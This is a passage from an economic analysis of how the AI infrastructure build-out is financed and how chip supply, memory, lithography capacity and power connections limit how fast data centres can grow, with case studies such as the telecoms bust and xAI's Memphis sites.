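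Investors have become somewhat choosier. Orders for a $25 billion Amazon bond came to 2.5 times the amount on sale, down from 3.2 times in March, according to FactSet. In August, 金融界 reported a sharp rise in the share of early orders that investors withdrew before buying. But companies kept selling bonds, and 樊志菁 reports that the extra yield investors want on corporate bonds was still below its long-run median in the autumn. That extra yield would probably have risen first if lenders were close to refusing to lend.

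**Private credit**, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, may be the weaker source. It pays for many of the data centres that hyperscalers lease. But the Fed found that more money was leaving some private-credit funds than entering them, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. When investors want their money back, a fund has less to lend for new data centres. Private credit also depends partly on banks, which lend to these funds as well as to technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles, utilities and related borrowers.

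### Interest rates and shareholders

Higher interest rates would make the build-out more expensive but might not stop it. Each extra percentage point adds only about 7 cents per processor-hour to the cost of a data centre built entirely with debt. For the hyperscalers, an extra point on $305 billion of new bonds would cost about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their operating cash flow.

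Rates affect share prices more, because much of an AI company's value depends on profits it may earn years from now, and investors value those profits less when safe bonds pay more. Government bond yields were already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies in November, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, since AI companies are competing with governments and other borrowers for the same savings.

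A low share price does not force a hyperscaler to stop building. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote them. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and reduces the value of the shares that employees receive as pay.

Shareholders have so far been uneasy but patient. Over the year to July 2026, Alphabet was the only one of the five hyperscalers whose shares beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and FactSet attributes much of the others' weakness to concern about capital spending. Alphabet's shares then fell in October. Meta's shares rose 17% in the first half of July, around the time of reports that it might sell spare computing capacity, which suggests that investors wanted AI spending to bring in cash sooner.

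In the November week when Anthropic began trading, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices later recovered in part. Anthropic still sold its shares above the expected range, and they rose on their first day. Investors evidently paid a record sum for one AI company's shares while worrying about AI shares in general, but this can't be relied on to happen again.

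### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors paying about half, mostly through debt. In November 2026, the Bank warned that AI finance had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread to others.

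The Bank puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, most of it off their balance sheets. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases yet to start and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. These totals overstate the danger in one respect, because they add up maximum payments over many years, and the companies will get computing capacity or equipment for much of the money. They still indicate how many other people's loans depend on promises from a handful of firms.

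If expected AI revenue fell, investors would sell AI shares, and hedge funds that had borrowed to buy them might also have to sell government bonds to repay their loans. Lenders would then look at their other exposure to AI. Because so much of it is in special-purpose companies and private funds, they might find it hard to tell safe borrowers from risky ones, and refuse to lend to either. The Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech in Milan that opacity can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

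Hedge funds cut their borrowing during the November sell-off, which made the price swings larger, but the Bank saw little effect on other markets. The Bank warns about how far losses could spread but gives little guidance on when lenders might pull back. In September and October, the Fed asked 23 banks, funds and advisers about risks to the financial system. Twenty named AI, compared with half of those it asked in the spring.

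The expansion requires so much money that investors have to stay optimistic for years. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects that it will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). If outsiders paid for half, they would supply about $640 billion a year for eight years, close to the record amount they lent in 2026.

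### What happened to telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending that averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. That boom is the most useful warning of what happens when outside money stops.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local telephone markets to new companies. Many of them borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable long before they had enough customers to pay for it. Equipment makers lent to them too. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier that used the money to buy Lucent's equipment and build its network.

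Technology shares began to fall in the spring of 2000. The new carriers could no longer sell shares to cover their losses, so their bonds looked riskier and lenders stopped buying them. The carriers then cut their equipment orders, which reduced the profits of the companies that had been lending to them. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost both a customer and a large part of its loan. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two much larger carriers, went bankrupt in 2002. American telecoms companies more than doubled their capital spending between 1996 and 2000, then cut it by about half by 2003.

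Established telephone companies still had cash from their existing customers, but they cut spending as well. Prices had collapsed, and bankrupt rivals' networks were for sale at a fraction of their construction cost. The estimate that losing outside capital would cut the AI industry's capex by nearly 40% assumes that hyperscalers put all their own cash into AI. The telecoms experience suggests that they might choose to spend much less.

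The comparison fails in some important ways, though. Most of the new carriers had little income of their own, while the hyperscalers can pay for more than half of the industry's capex without outside money. The Fed also says that strong cash flow meant the hyperscalers needed less debt than the telecoms companies did, but only until 2026. Telecoms companies left most of their new fibre unused for years, whereas nearly all AI chips were in use in the autumn of 2026, although some start-ups had begun to sublet theirs.

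AI computing capacity is more vulnerable to a loss of funding than fibre was, because chips have shorter useful lives. Fibre laid in 1999 carried traffic for decades after its first owners failed, and the cheap capacity helped later internet companies grow. If outside money for AI disappeared and nobody else paid for replacement chips, much of the computing capacity it had bought would be gone within three to six years, and new users would inherit mainly the buildings and power connections.

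## How fast could chip production grow if money were no limit?

In late 2025 Google asked TSMC to make many more of its TPU chips, but TSMC's lines were full and it could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google had plenty of cash, but Nvidia had signed firm orders earlier. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave this account in a March 2026 interview and had pieced it together from supply-chain data.

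### Following an order back through the factories

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC cuts an accelerator's processors from a finished wafer about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packages them with high-bandwidth memory about 8 weeks before. TSMC would first have to make the wafer, so a new order would take well over four months even if every supplier had spare capacity. In late 2026 few suppliers did, so the wait depended on how long it takes to add capacity.

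| Stage | Who controls it | Time to add capacity | Plans for 2027 and 2028 | Does cash shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with help from SPIL and Amkor | 1 to 3 years | TSMC publishes no total | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 2 years | First large new factories in late 2027 or 2028 | A little |
| Leading-edge wafers and clean rooms | TSMC (about 90%) | 2 to 3 years | Capex of about $80 billion, then $100 billion (analyst's estimate) | A little |
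| Lithography machines | ASML | New orders may wait until 2029 | About 85 machines, then 110 | Hardly |

Spending has increased packaging capacity more than any other part of chip production. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, could handle about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as many. Even so, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

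Memory production is slower to expand because it needs new factories, which memory makers stopped building after losing money in 2023. Patel says that prices took about a year to reflect AI's demand for memory, and that the companies took another three to six months to start construction. Until those factories open, a buyer with more money can mostly just outbid other buyers. A memory maker can sometimes save time by buying an existing building, as Micron did when it bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

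A chip factory's clean room is a hall where the air changes every few seconds to keep dust levels very low. Patel considers clean rooms the tightest limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, because without them chipmakers have nowhere to put new machines. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst who expects TSMC to expand in Taiwan, Arizona and possibly Japan to add capacity for its 3-nanometre process, which makes the newest AI chips. TSMC would add part of this capacity by converting lines that make much older chips and reusing their clean rooms.

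The same analyst, at the investment bank TD Cowen, thinks TSMC could get 38 lithography machines in 2027 but would like about 45. If so, a shortage of machines will begin to limit the largest chipmaker about a year earlier than Patel expected.

### Why lithography machines are hard to speed up

The finest circuits on a chip need lithography with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. A laser hits each droplet of molten tin three times to make it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with curved mirrors coated in many extremely thin layers. Between exposures, the machine has to line up the wafer to within a few nanometres.

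The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18, so ASML needs fewer than 1,200 for its 2026 output and would need about 2,000 to build 110 machines. Zeiss works more like an instrument workshop than a mass producer, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there make the mirrors. New technicians take a long time to become useful. ASML also has to assemble and test each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it, which takes months.

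In July, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year and that the company was looking for ways to raise output by more than 30% in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

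ASML's large payouts to shareholders show that it is not short of cash. It is increasing output by shortening its tests, converting research space in its clean rooms to production and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the plan requires no new clean rooms.

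These plans also show that forecasts of ASML's output can change quickly. In March Patel expected about 80 machines in 2027 and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering an output of 110 in 2028. Money had little direct effect on this change, which evidently came from greater confidence that customers would keep ordering.

### From machines to accelerators

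Patel's figures make it possible to estimate how many accelerators the world's EUV machines could produce. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. The chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems take 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers, mostly memory, bring the total to about 2 million.
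3. A machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt therefore takes 3.4 machines working for a year.
4. Chipmakers had about 275 machines at the start of 2026, the middle of Patel's range. ASML adds 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years, each machine starts work the following January, and none retire.
5. Each accelerator uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so a gigawatt holds 400,000. This is a guess for Rubin. The previous generation used about 1.7 kilowatts.

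| Year | EUV machines at work | Gigawatts if all made AI chips | Gigawatts if half did | Accelerators if half did, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 81 | 41 | 16 |
| 2027 | 340 | 101 | 50 | 20 |
| 2028 | 425 | 126 | 63 | 25 |
| 2029 | 535 | 158 | 79 | 32 |

The totals are rough, but an estimate based on wafer supply gives a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025 at 3.2 million to 3.5 million. At 61,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would have been enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts if none had gone to phones or PCs.

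AI chips were probably using a quarter to a third of EUV capacity in 2026. JPMorgan's forecast of 16.3 million AI chips for the year includes many smaller than Rubin. At 1.2 to 1.7 kilowatts each, all 16.3 million would need 20 to 28 gigawatts, compared with the 81 gigawatts in the first row.

The growth rate in the table is more reliable than the totals. The number of machines in use rises by about 25% a year, because each year's output adds to a large existing fleet. Even if ASML built 150 machines in 2028 instead of 110, the fleet in 2029 would be only 7% larger.

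Money can't be the obstacle to faster growth, at least for the buyers. The 3.4 ASML machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, and they can keep making chips for many more years. Patel puts the cost of the finished gigawatt at about $50 billion, so doubling ASML's price would hardly change the cost of a data centre.

### What can expand sooner

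Upgrading existing machines raises capacity faster than adding new ones. If 340 machines each ran 10% faster, the gain would equal 34 extra machines, more than the increase in yearly output ASML plans for 2027. Customers are buying upgrades, and ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters just as much. Raising it from 70% to 80% gives a chipmaker 14% more working chips from the same wafers and lithography. Yields usually rise as a factory gains experience with a process, so part of this gain comes without new equipment, although each new generation of chips tends to start from a lower yield.

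Chipmakers can also move capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Apple used most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2025 and has been moving to a newer process, which leaves room for AI chips. If AI uses at most about a third of EUV capacity, it could still double its share, and the market researcher IDC expects phone and PC makers to cut production again in 2027. Patel therefore seems to overstate the case in arguing that this source has run out because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But TSMC may resist the shift. Patel reports that it would rather use wafers for Amazon's ordinary processors than for Amazon's AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the processors.

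Memory is less interchangeable than wafers. High-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI takes the place of three or four that could have gone into phones. Using ordinary memory in accelerators would avoid this loss, but the processor would then spend much of its time waiting for data. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory sends about 2.5 terabytes a second through 13 millimetres of the chip's edge. Ordinary memory sends 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space, at least 20 times less.

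Better chip designs give the largest gains without new factories. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. Some of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers, which AI models tolerate well, but designers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4 and can't go much lower. Faster memory and better links between chips still help, though measures of raw computing speed don't capture these gains. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

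A more desperate option is to make AI chips in older factories that don't need EUV. Nvidia's A100 from 2020 was made on an older process, and a recent Blackwell chip is only about three times as fast at the same numerical precision. The gap can be wider for large models, because they run across many chips and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Patel says that Blackwell runs some large models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation before it, although Nvidia made both on essentially the same process. Not all of those improvements would carry over to chips made in an older factory. Patel thinks buyers might accept worse chips if computing became scarce enough.

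### What other buyers pay

AI orders and multi-year contracts now take about half of the world's capacity to make memory and flash storage, according to IDC's December 2026 forecast (reported in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*, Faisal, 2026). IDC doesn't expect supply to ease until late 2028. Until then, phone and PC buyers will pay part of the cost of AI's growth.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
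| Phones shipped, millions | 1,090 (−14%) | 953 (−12.6%) |
| PCs shipped, millions | 255 (−13.9%) | 227 (−11.2%) |
| Average phone price | $585 | $682 |

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the 2027 price and the 16.5% increase used to calculate the 2026 price. The average price was about $455 in 2025, judging by *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, an August forecast for IDC by Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026). If both forecasts are right, the average phone will cost 50% more in 2027 than in 2025.

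IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and before December it had forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That fall of 353 million is larger than the fall in all phone shipments, about 314 million, so shipments above $200 must rise slightly, presumably because some phones that used to cost $180 will cost $220.

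By Patel's figures, the price of phone memory rose from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. That adds about $100 to Apple's cost of making an iPhone with 12 gigabytes, a tenth of a $1,000 price. It adds $34 to the cost of making a basic phone with 4 gigabytes, about a sixth of a $200 price, and the basic phone's maker has less profit to absorb the increase.

Making fewer phones and PCs would free only a modest part of the memory that AI chips need. The drop in the number made between 2025 and 2027 would free about 2.4 billion gigabytes, assuming 4 gigabytes per phone and 16 per PC. High-bandwidth memory takes up more wafer area per gigabyte, so the same wafers would supply two to three million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. JPMorgan expects 23.3 million AI chips in 2027. The rest of the memory has to come from higher output, or from putting less memory in the devices that people still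 buy.

### Why suppliers hold back

Even with prices this high, memory makers have reason not to build as fast as they can. A new factory earns nothing during the two years of construction, and it then has to earn money for much longer than that to be worth building.

Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, opens in 2028 and runs for ten years. It earns $6 billion in a year of shortage and $1 billion in any other year. If the shortage lasts through 2031, the factory earns $30 billion in total. If the shortage ends after 2029, the factory earns $20 billion and just recovers its cost. If the shortage ends before the factory opens, the owner loses half the investment. IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, when much of the new capacity opens, so even an owner who correctly predicted the boom could build too late to benefit from it.

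Other owners' decisions add to the risk. All three memory makers see the same high prices, and if they all build, their combined output can end the shortage. They know this from previous gluts, such as the one in 2023.

A long contract would reduce the owner's risk. If a customer promised the owner $4 billion a year for the factory's first five years, whatever happened to the market, the owner would earn $25 billion in all three cases, giving up the best outcome to avoid the worst two. Nvidia's prepayments and long memory contracts offer similar protection, though the contracts are worth less if AI demand collapses and Nvidia can't honour them.

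Caution also builds up along the supply chain. Patel says each company plans for slightly less than its customer asks for. If an AI developer wants 100 units of capacity and each of five suppliers behind it discounts the request by 10%, the last one prepares for only 59. Suppliers have reason to discount, because customers in a shortage often order more than they need and cancel later. Orders that can't be cancelled therefore persuade suppliers more than forecasts do, and they were a large part of how Nvidia secured capacity at TSMC before Google did.

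Unlimited money would help most if buyers committed it several years ahead. A promise made in 2026 to buy chips through 2032 could lead Zeiss to train more people and memory makers to start more buildings. The same money offered in 2028 would mainly raise prices for that year's output.

### Can AI developers keep growing faster than the chip supply?

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a pause between chip generations, because its data end before Nvidia's first Rubin sales.

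The EUV estimate suggests that growth of this kind could continue for about two more years. Suppose AI's share of EUV capacity doubles from 30% in 2026 to 60% in 2028, an increase of 41% a year. The fleet of machines grows 25% a year, and computing per watt grows 40% a year. Multiplying these rates (1.25 × 1.41 × 1.40) gives growth of about 2.5 times a year. In practice, memory production may not keep up until new memory factories open.

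Once AI's share stops rising, only the other two sources of growth remain. New computing power would then grow about 1.75-fold a year, doubling every 15 months. Faster machines or an unusually good generation of chips could raise that rate, but AI buyers could no longer gain capacity by outbidding phone makers.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The two companies could grow faster than the total because they started small and could take a larger share by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that together they used about 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

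That can't continue indefinitely. If two developers with 20% of the total keep quadrupling every year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach 100% in under three and a half years. They would have to slow down well before then, because Google and Meta are unlikely to give up their own chips.

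A calculation based on electric power gives a similar result. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. If their combined power tripled every year, as OpenAI's has, they would need about 270 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Over those four years, half of the world's EUV machines could make enough chips for only about 233 gigawatts, and that total would have to supply all buyers.

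After that point, developers could quadruple their computing power only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise. Even constant spending on chips would add to the stock for years, and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

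## How fast can powered data centres be built?

An accelerator earns nothing until it is in a building with enough power and cooling to run it. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an account of the International Energy Agency's latest outlook, reports that builders can finish a large data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. The opening date of a large site therefore usually depends on when it can get electricity.

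### The longest wait sets the date

The table shows the main steps for a large American site. The times for permits and electrical equipment are rough estimates, and individual projects vary a lot. Transformers reduce the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear cuts off a circuit when there is a fault.

| Step | Typical time | Earliest start | Does money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | 6 months to 2 years | At once | A little |
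| Grid connection with a new line or substation | 4 to 6 years | Once the builder has a site | A little |
| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | Before the builder has a site | Yes, by ordering early |
| Switchgear | 1 to 2 years | Before the builder has a site | Yes, by ordering early |
| Building and cooling | 1 to 3 years | After permits | Yes |
| Servers | About 6 months to buy, then weeks per hall to install | During construction | Mainly by outbidding others |

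Most of these steps can run in parallel. Suppose a builder applies for a grid connection and orders transformers on the first day. Permits take a year, construction takes two more, the transformers arrive after three years and the grid connection after five. The site opens after five years, and the finished building has no power for the last two. Paying to halve the construction time would not open the site any sooner. If the builder could generate its own power within three years, the site would open two years earlier, and faster construction and transformer delivery would then be worth paying for.

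Money helps most when a builder spends it early. Large companies order transformers before they know which site will use them, and they buy sites that already have strong grid connections, such as old factories, closed power stations and bitcoin mines. Lake Mariner, where Google backs the rent on buildings for Anthropic, is on the site of a former coal plant. The supply of such sites is limited, and some of the best are already taken.

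Builders also open large sites in stages, so the first hall earns money while they build the others. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the developer Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due in late 2029 or 2030, four or five years after work began.

### What is a year of earlier power worth?

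At a rent of $6 per processor-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre brings in about $31.5 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates its full yearly cost, including running costs and a return on the investment, at $8.5 billion. At that rent, a year of operation therefore leaves the owner $23 billion above full cost, or $1.9 billion a month.

Suppose a gas plant on the site could power the servers a year before the grid connection arrives. A site with one gigawatt of servers needs up to about 1.5 gigawatts in total, based on Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt of server power and per gigawatt of total power. The plant also needs spare generators, so the builder might buy 2.5 gigawatts of generators in total. At $2,500 per kilowatt, they would cost about $6.3 billion. If power from the plant costs twice as much as grid power, the electricity bill rises by $0.6 billion.

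The owner would be $16 billion better off even if it scrapped the whole plant when the grid connection arrived. In that case, it would break even at a rent of just under $3 an hour. In practice, it could keep the generators as backup or sell them, so the cost of starting a year early is lower.

This assumes that getting power a year early adds an extra year of high rents. If chips last five years from whenever they are switched on, and rents never change, the owner only earns the same income a year sooner. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth about $8 billion, which would still just cover the cost of the gas plant. Rents are more likely to fall as supply catches up with demand, which makes the first year the most valuable. An owner that already has the chips loses even more from a delay, because the chips age in storage.

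### Generating power on site

The waits and costs below are approximate, based on prices and delivery dates that suppliers quoted in 2025 and early 2026.

| Source of power | Wait for a new order | Cost per kilowatt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection with a new line | 4 to 6 years | Depends on the distance, usually the cheapest | Queues and permits |
| Large gas turbines | 4 to 7 years | $2,000 to $2,800 | Few free production slots |
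| Small turbines and gas engines | 1 to 3 years | $1,500 to $2,500 | More fuel per unit of power, local air pollution |
| Fuel cells | A few months to 2 years | $3,000 to $5,000 | High price, cells wear out |
| Batteries (four hours) | About 1 year | $800 to $1,300 | Store power but don't produce it |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cost the most, but they arrive in small, factory-assembled units. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre within 90 days. On the figures above, an extra $2,000 per kilowatt for 2.5 gigawatts of fuel cells would come to $5 billion, and opening three months earlier would more than recover that. But no supplier could deliver that much capacity to many customers at once.

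Large turbines are the most efficient way to burn gas, but a builder that orders one today may wait longer than it would for a grid connection. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of them. The companies are expanding cautiously, partly because orders collapsed after an American boom in gas plants around 2000. Orders rose 70% in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will get data centres running sooner if many builders try it. A single company can avoid the wait for a grid connection by buying turbines, but if every company does so, they will have to wait for turbines instead.

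On-site plants also need more capacity than the demand they serve. The grid has thousands of generators, so losing one has little effect, but a site that depends on ten needs several spares to cover repairs and breakdowns. The IEA puts the necessary excess at 30% to 70%. The power use of AI servers can also swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second, much faster than a turbine can adjust. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

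Using satellite tracking, the agency found that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. Small nuclear reactors will come too late to make much difference this decade. Data-centre companies had signed agreements for 45 gigawatts of them by the end of 2025, but the first are due only around 2030.

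### Queues, regulators and neighbours

Before a grid operator connects a large site, it checks whether the site could overload any line or transformer on the worst day of the year. If so, someone has to pay for an upgrade, and the operator has to repeat some of its studies whenever a project ahead in the queue drops out. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in such queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, and many will never go ahead.

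Some applicants ask for power in several places but intend to build in only one. A rule change in Ohio showed how common this can be. In July 2025 the state's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they book, even if they use less. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

Regulators want commitments like these because a utility recovers the cost of new lines from its customers over decades. If a data centre never arrives, or leaves after five years, households may have to pay for the line. A rich builder can offer to bear this risk, which is one of the few ways money speeds up an official decision. Public hearings and pollution permits follow legal timetables, so money does less to speed them up.

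The quickest remedy is probably to let data centres connect on condition that they cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The IEA thinks flexible connections, together with equipment that gets more out of existing lines, could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects in the queues. Switching off for 50 hours a year would cost the one-gigawatt site only about $180 million in rent, as much as a three-day delay. It might lose no rent if batteries or backup generators covered those hours. Builders have often resisted such terms because they promise their own customers uninterrupted service, but on these figures the terms are worth accepting if they bring power even a month sooner.

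The cost of local opposition is harder to estimate. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, after protests about its use of water and power. The developer kept planning to build on the same land, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling design that would use less water. Opponents can delay or change a project without stopping it, though a builder with less money might have given up.

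Skilled workers are scarce too. Training an electrician in the United States usually takes four or five years, and a data centre needs far more electrical work than an ordinary warehouse. High pay draws electricians from other building sites, often including other data centres, so it speeds up individual projects more than overall construction. Factories can reduce the work needed on site by wiring power and cooling equipment into finished modules.

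### The outlook to 2030

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' current policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is about double the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 and slightly above the 950 the agency projected earlier in 2026.

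Demand is concentrated in a few places. The IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). That averages about 540 megawatts a site, and the total is about equal to Great Britain's peak demand. 王 reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would together need more power than the local system now supplies at its peak. That is much more than the local grid could connect within a few years.

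Fuel is less of a problem than delivery, at least in the United States. The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres there by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). CO₂ emissions are one reason some governments and neighbours object to new sites.

The outlook in effect forecasts that the build-out will stop accelerating. It projects that investors will spend about $4 trillion on data centres by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. If the $4 trillion covers the five years from 2026, it averages $800 billion a year, about the annual rate at which the AI industry was already spending in late 2026.

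The agency's forecast also fits poorly with forecasts of chip supply. O'Sullivan reports that the agency expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, with more than three quarters, or roughly 90 gigawatts, for AI. JPMorgan forecasts that chipmakers will ship 39.6 million AI chips in 2026 and 2027. At 1.2 to 1.7 kilowatts each, they would need 48 to 67 gigawatts. That would leave at most 42 gigawatts for the following three years, or 14 a year, compared with at least 28 for the chips shipped in 2027.

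One of these forecasts must be wrong, unless new chips mostly replace old ones. If the IEA is right, electricity will overtake chips as the main limit by about 2028, and owners will have chips they cannot switch on. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that this was already a risk for his company. But in November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud companies were using all the Nvidia capacity they had, so few chips can have been waiting for power. The IEA assumes that today's policies and equipment shortages will continue, and builders have strong reasons to work around both.

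### Late deliveries

Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because some contracts for GPU capacity from other cloud companies slipped from 2026 into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft now expects its capex to grow faster when that capacity arrives. Construction delays at specialist AI clouds caused the slippage, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report on an investigation that used satellite images.

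The cut was less than 3% of Microsoft's budget, but delays matter much more to a small supplier. IREN, a specialist cloud company that Microsoft has hired, postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud brought in $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualised. Each month at that level instead of the target costs IREN about $270 million in revenue, while it still has to pay interest on its debt.

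### How xAI built faster

The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a project of that scale typically takes about two years. xAI was faster largely because it moved into an empty factory, avoiding most of the construction, and brought in gas turbines on trailers while it waited for more grid power. It doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, so the full site of roughly 300 megawatts took about seven months.

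Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines on the site and said xAI was running them without the permits that air-pollution law requires. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced it would sue, arguing that the fumes were harming nearby Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines the next month.

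xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2. It bought a large warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and put turbines on the site of an old power station just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to a year without a permit. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear that turbines like these do need permits. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that month that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts. It came close to a gigawatt only in the autumn, about 18 months after xAI bought the building.

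That is still very fast for a gigawatt, but the whole industry would find the shortcuts hard to copy because they depended on empty buildings, turbines available at short notice and local officials willing to wait for the paperwork.

### Do larger projects take longer?

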